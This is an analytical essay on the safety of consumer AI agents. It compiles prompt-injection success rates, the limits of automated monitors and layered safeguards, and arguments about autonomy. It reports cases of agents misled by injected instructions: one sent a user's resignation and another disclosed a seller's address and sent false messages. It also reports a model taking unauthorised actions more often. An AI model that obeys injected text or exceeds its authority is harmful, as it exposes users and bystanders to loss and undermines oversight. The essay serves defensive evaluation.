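When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the long-term goal was for users to trust the agent as they would a competent and security-aware "colleague or friend". He did not claim in the statement that the agent had reached that level. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) reproduces the statement with a critic's comments.

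In some ways an agent is already a safer choice than a relative or carer. If Meta's design works, Muse can use a password without seeing it, whereas a relative who knows the password can write it down. Relatives and carers also sometimes steal money, which an agent has no use for.

But an agent can fall for a prompt injection that a friend would ignore. A flaw in an agent can also affect everyone who uses it, whereas a dishonest friend harms one household. To show that agents are safer overall, a provider would have to compare how often agents and friends cause losses, and no provider seems to have published such a comparison. The argument also doesn't apply to people who don't share their passwords with anyone.

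### Gradual release teaches what tests can't

Providers have good reason to release an agent to a small group first. OpenAI told Operator's outside testers to avoid tasks that could do real harm. It acknowledged that their findings therefore "may not fully capture the worst-case real-world risks", and began with a limited preview to watch real use closely.

This approach worked well in a case described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). OpenAI had given a limited number of its own staff a model trained for long tasks. During this internal use, the model failed in ways that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long tasks, much as Summer Yue's agent forgot hers, and it trained them to do better. It also added a monitor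 that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user. According to OpenAI, progress on the new tests led to safer behaviour after release.

When Atlas launched, Stuckey acknowledged that prompt injection remained an "unsolved security problem". OpenAI later shipped a security update because it had found a new class of attacks through automated internal testing. In one example, an agent working through an inbox sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. The update was welcome, but OpenAI could have done more of this testing before the launch. The public used the weaker version until the update.

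Muse's actions affected a man who had never agreed to help test an agent. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the Guardian's interview with him. He came for Robb's keyboard with his wife and daughter, waited 20 minutes and gave up. An hour later he got another false message from Robb's account, apologising for having "got tied up". Meta went over the incident with Robb but doesn't appear to have announced what it changed as a result.

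A gradual release also needs a rule for when to move to the next stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the agent launched with watch mode on sensitive sites, narrow internet access from its command line, and memory turned off so that an attacker couldn't steal its contents. OpenAI wrote that it "may revisit" each of these restrictions, but didn't name a test result that would justify doing so. Today's always-on agents remember what users tell them and work while those users are away. The models have improved, so dropping the restrictions may well have been reasonable, but outsiders can't check that against any standard OpenAI set in advance.

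### Measured rates of prompt injection

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's approach as "defense in depth", in which each safeguard is meant to catch problems that another misses.

Providers have published more figures on prompt injection than on most other risks to consumers. Some of the figures below are second-hand, taken from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, manveerc's *The Prompt Injection Problem* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). Lower rates are better.

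| Date | System | Test conditions | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions | 62% without safeguards, 47% with written instructions only, 23% for the final model | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, model only | Visual browser, scenarios from attack testing | 5% for irrelevant instructions, 22% for leaking data already in the conversation, 33% for fetching and leaking data | OpenAI |
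| Late 2025 | Claude's browser extension | Attacker that adapts, with 100 attempts per environment | 1% with improved safeguards | PYMNTS |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | Up to 200 attempts | 17.8% on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th without safeguards, 57.1% by the 200th with them | VentureBeat |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, operating a computer | Automated attacks, all safeguards on | 8% on the first attempt, 50% with unlimited attempts | manveerc |
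| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | Instructions placed in outside content | 2.87% | Cross |

The tests in the table differ too much to be read as one trend, but most comparisons within a single test show progress. On one set of browser scenarios, the failure rate fell from 18% for Operator's first model to 11% for its second and 5% for ChatGPT agent. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

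But attempts to make the agent fetch private data and leak it succeeded more often against the newer ChatGPT agent (33%) than against Operator's second model (25%). These figures cover the models alone, so the monitors and confirmations around them might have stopped some of the attacks.

How well an agent resists attacks also depends heavily on where it operates. Opus 4.6, which did badly when operating a computer, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for attacks through connectors but 0.910 for attacks through function calls, the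 commands a model uses to operate other software. Coding tests are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will resist attacks when it shops on the open web.

Opus 5's result of zero is impressive but doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit may be too low, because attackers don't choose their methods at random.

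### From one attempt to many

A low rate per attempt can become a high risk over a year. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A hypothetical agent that encounters one injected instruction a week and follows 2% of such instructions has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.98⁵²) of following at least one over 52 weeks. If it follows only 0.1%, the chance falls to about 5%.

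The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so that resisting one attack doesn't affect the agent's chance of resisting the next. The results for Opus 4.6 show that this assumption can be badly wrong. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts that an attacker would almost certainly succeed within about 24 tries, but 21.4% of the attacks had still failed after 200. Some situations are evidently much harder to attack than others, so the formula overstates the risk from repeated attempts on the same target.

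A provider can estimate the total number of successful attacks without assuming that attacks are independent. Suppose one in 1,000 of Muse's 2.5 million daily users encounters an injected instruction each day, and the agent obeys 2% of these instructions. These invented rates would mean 50 successful attacks a day. An individual user might reasonably accept the risk even though the provider could expect victims every day.

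### Whether the safeguards add up

Layers help most when they catch different failures. Tenten, a site for developers, reports results from OpenAI's internal test of unintended behaviour by agents operating a computer, with and without an automated reviewer:

| Model | Without the reviewer | With the reviewer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% | 25% |

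If the reviewer had caught the same share of Astra's failures as of Sol's, only about 0.5% would have remained. It probably caught a smaller share because Astra, the better model, no longer made the obvious mistakes. Multiplying the success rates of separate safeguards can therefore make the system look much safer than it is.

A safeguard can also do well in a test because its designers already know the attacks. Operator's injection monitor caught 99% of 77 attempts that OpenAI had collected from its own attack testing. It had earlier caught 79%, and OpenAI closed most of the gap in one day after new discoveries. Fast updates help after an attack, but an unfamiliar attack may get through before anyone updates the monitor.

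Other safeguards limit the damage from an agent's mistakes. Meta says that eligible purchases Muse makes through Stripe's Link come with free returns and cover for lost or damaged items. This could help someone whose agent bought the wrong shoes, but not if the agent gave away their address.

Meta has published a simpler principle for developers, the Agents Rule of Two. As the security company Sophos summarises it, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted content, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The rule limits what an agent can do if an attack succeeds, so it doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks.

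When Muse sells something on Marketplace, it reads strangers' messages, has access to the seller's address and sends replies. Robb had chosen "always allow", so he had no part in the decision to send his address. If the Sentinel, the agent that checks everything Muse sends out, worked as Meta describes, it approved sending the address.

### What providers don't publish

When OpenAI released Operator, its rule was not to deploy a model that scored above "medium", after safeguards, in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It gave no such limit for prompt injections or mistaken purchases, so readers can't tell how close a 23% susceptibility to prompt injections was to a level OpenAI would have considered unacceptable. OpenAI reviewed the remaining cases by hand and judged only one truly concerning, which its monitor caught.

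Providers also leave out how often agents cause harm in real use. They could publish how many payments users dispute per million tasks, or how many messages an agent sends against instructions. Laboratory tests can't measure these rates, because the harm also depends on how often attackers target agents and which accounts people connect. Providers would miss some incidents, since users don't always notice them, but users would still learn more from an incomplete count than from a general warning.

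Outsiders can rarely check providers' safety claims. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined 30 agents and found that developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of them and no results of outside testing for 23. The index predates Muse and dots. OpenAI had several security organisations attack ChatGPT agent, but it withheld the details to avoid helping future attackers. It could have published the attacks' success rate without describing the methods.

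Public contests suggest why outside testing matters. Gray Swan invited people to attack 50 agents from ten laboratories, and they got every agent to violate its policies, with 60,000 violations in total, or about one in every 25 chats. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that fixed tests create a false sense of security because real attackers adapt. The contest's violation rate can't be applied to everyday use, since participants were trying to cause failures and the models are now old. Gray Swan also sells security services, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

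OpenAI has proposed something more demanding for AI training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it calls for structured safety documents before a company continues certain large training runs. Its "aspirational north star" is for these to become safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case for a consumer agent would have to state how much risk is acceptable and to whom, and show that the product stays within that limit.

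### The case against high autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) places agents on a scale of autonomy and argues that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control. The most autonomous agents on the scale can write and run their own code without limits set by people. The paper concludes that nobody should build these, and it favours partly autonomous agents that people can still control.

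Muse and dots don't clearly belong at the top of that scale, because users can set limits on what they may do. But the reasoning also applies to high autonomy short of the maximum. The argument against offering it to consumers runs roughly as follows:

1. The more an agent does without asking, the more harm a mistake or an attack can cause before anyone notices.
2. Consumers can't assess this risk, and some of it falls on people who never agreed to it.
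3. A less autonomous agent could provide most of the benefit.
4. Providers should therefore not offer highly autonomous agents until they can show that the risk is acceptable.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. A user loses little by confirming a large purchase herself, but stopping to confirm 30 small errands a week may take more time than the agent saves.

The providers' best reply is that human approval is a weak safeguard. Tired people approve dangerous actions that an automated reviewer would block, and models are improving quickly, as the drop in unintended behaviour from 22.0% to 2.4% suggests. Providers could add that people who can't get an agent from a large company may run an open-source one with fewer protections, as Yue did.

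This is a strong argument, but it concerns the error rate per task, and autonomy also increases the number of tasks. An agent that fails a ninth as often but does 20 times as many tasks will still make about twice as many errors. Progress has also been uneven. NeuralTrust notes that GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributed this to GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence, which also makes a model useful for long errands.

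The evidence supports making agents ask permission for some actions, even if the user once pressed "always allow", until providers publish real failure rates. The case for this is strongest where a stranger's message can lead the agent to disclose private information or spend money. The evidence doesn't justify keeping agents from consumers altogether, since many tasks are harmless and easy to undo.
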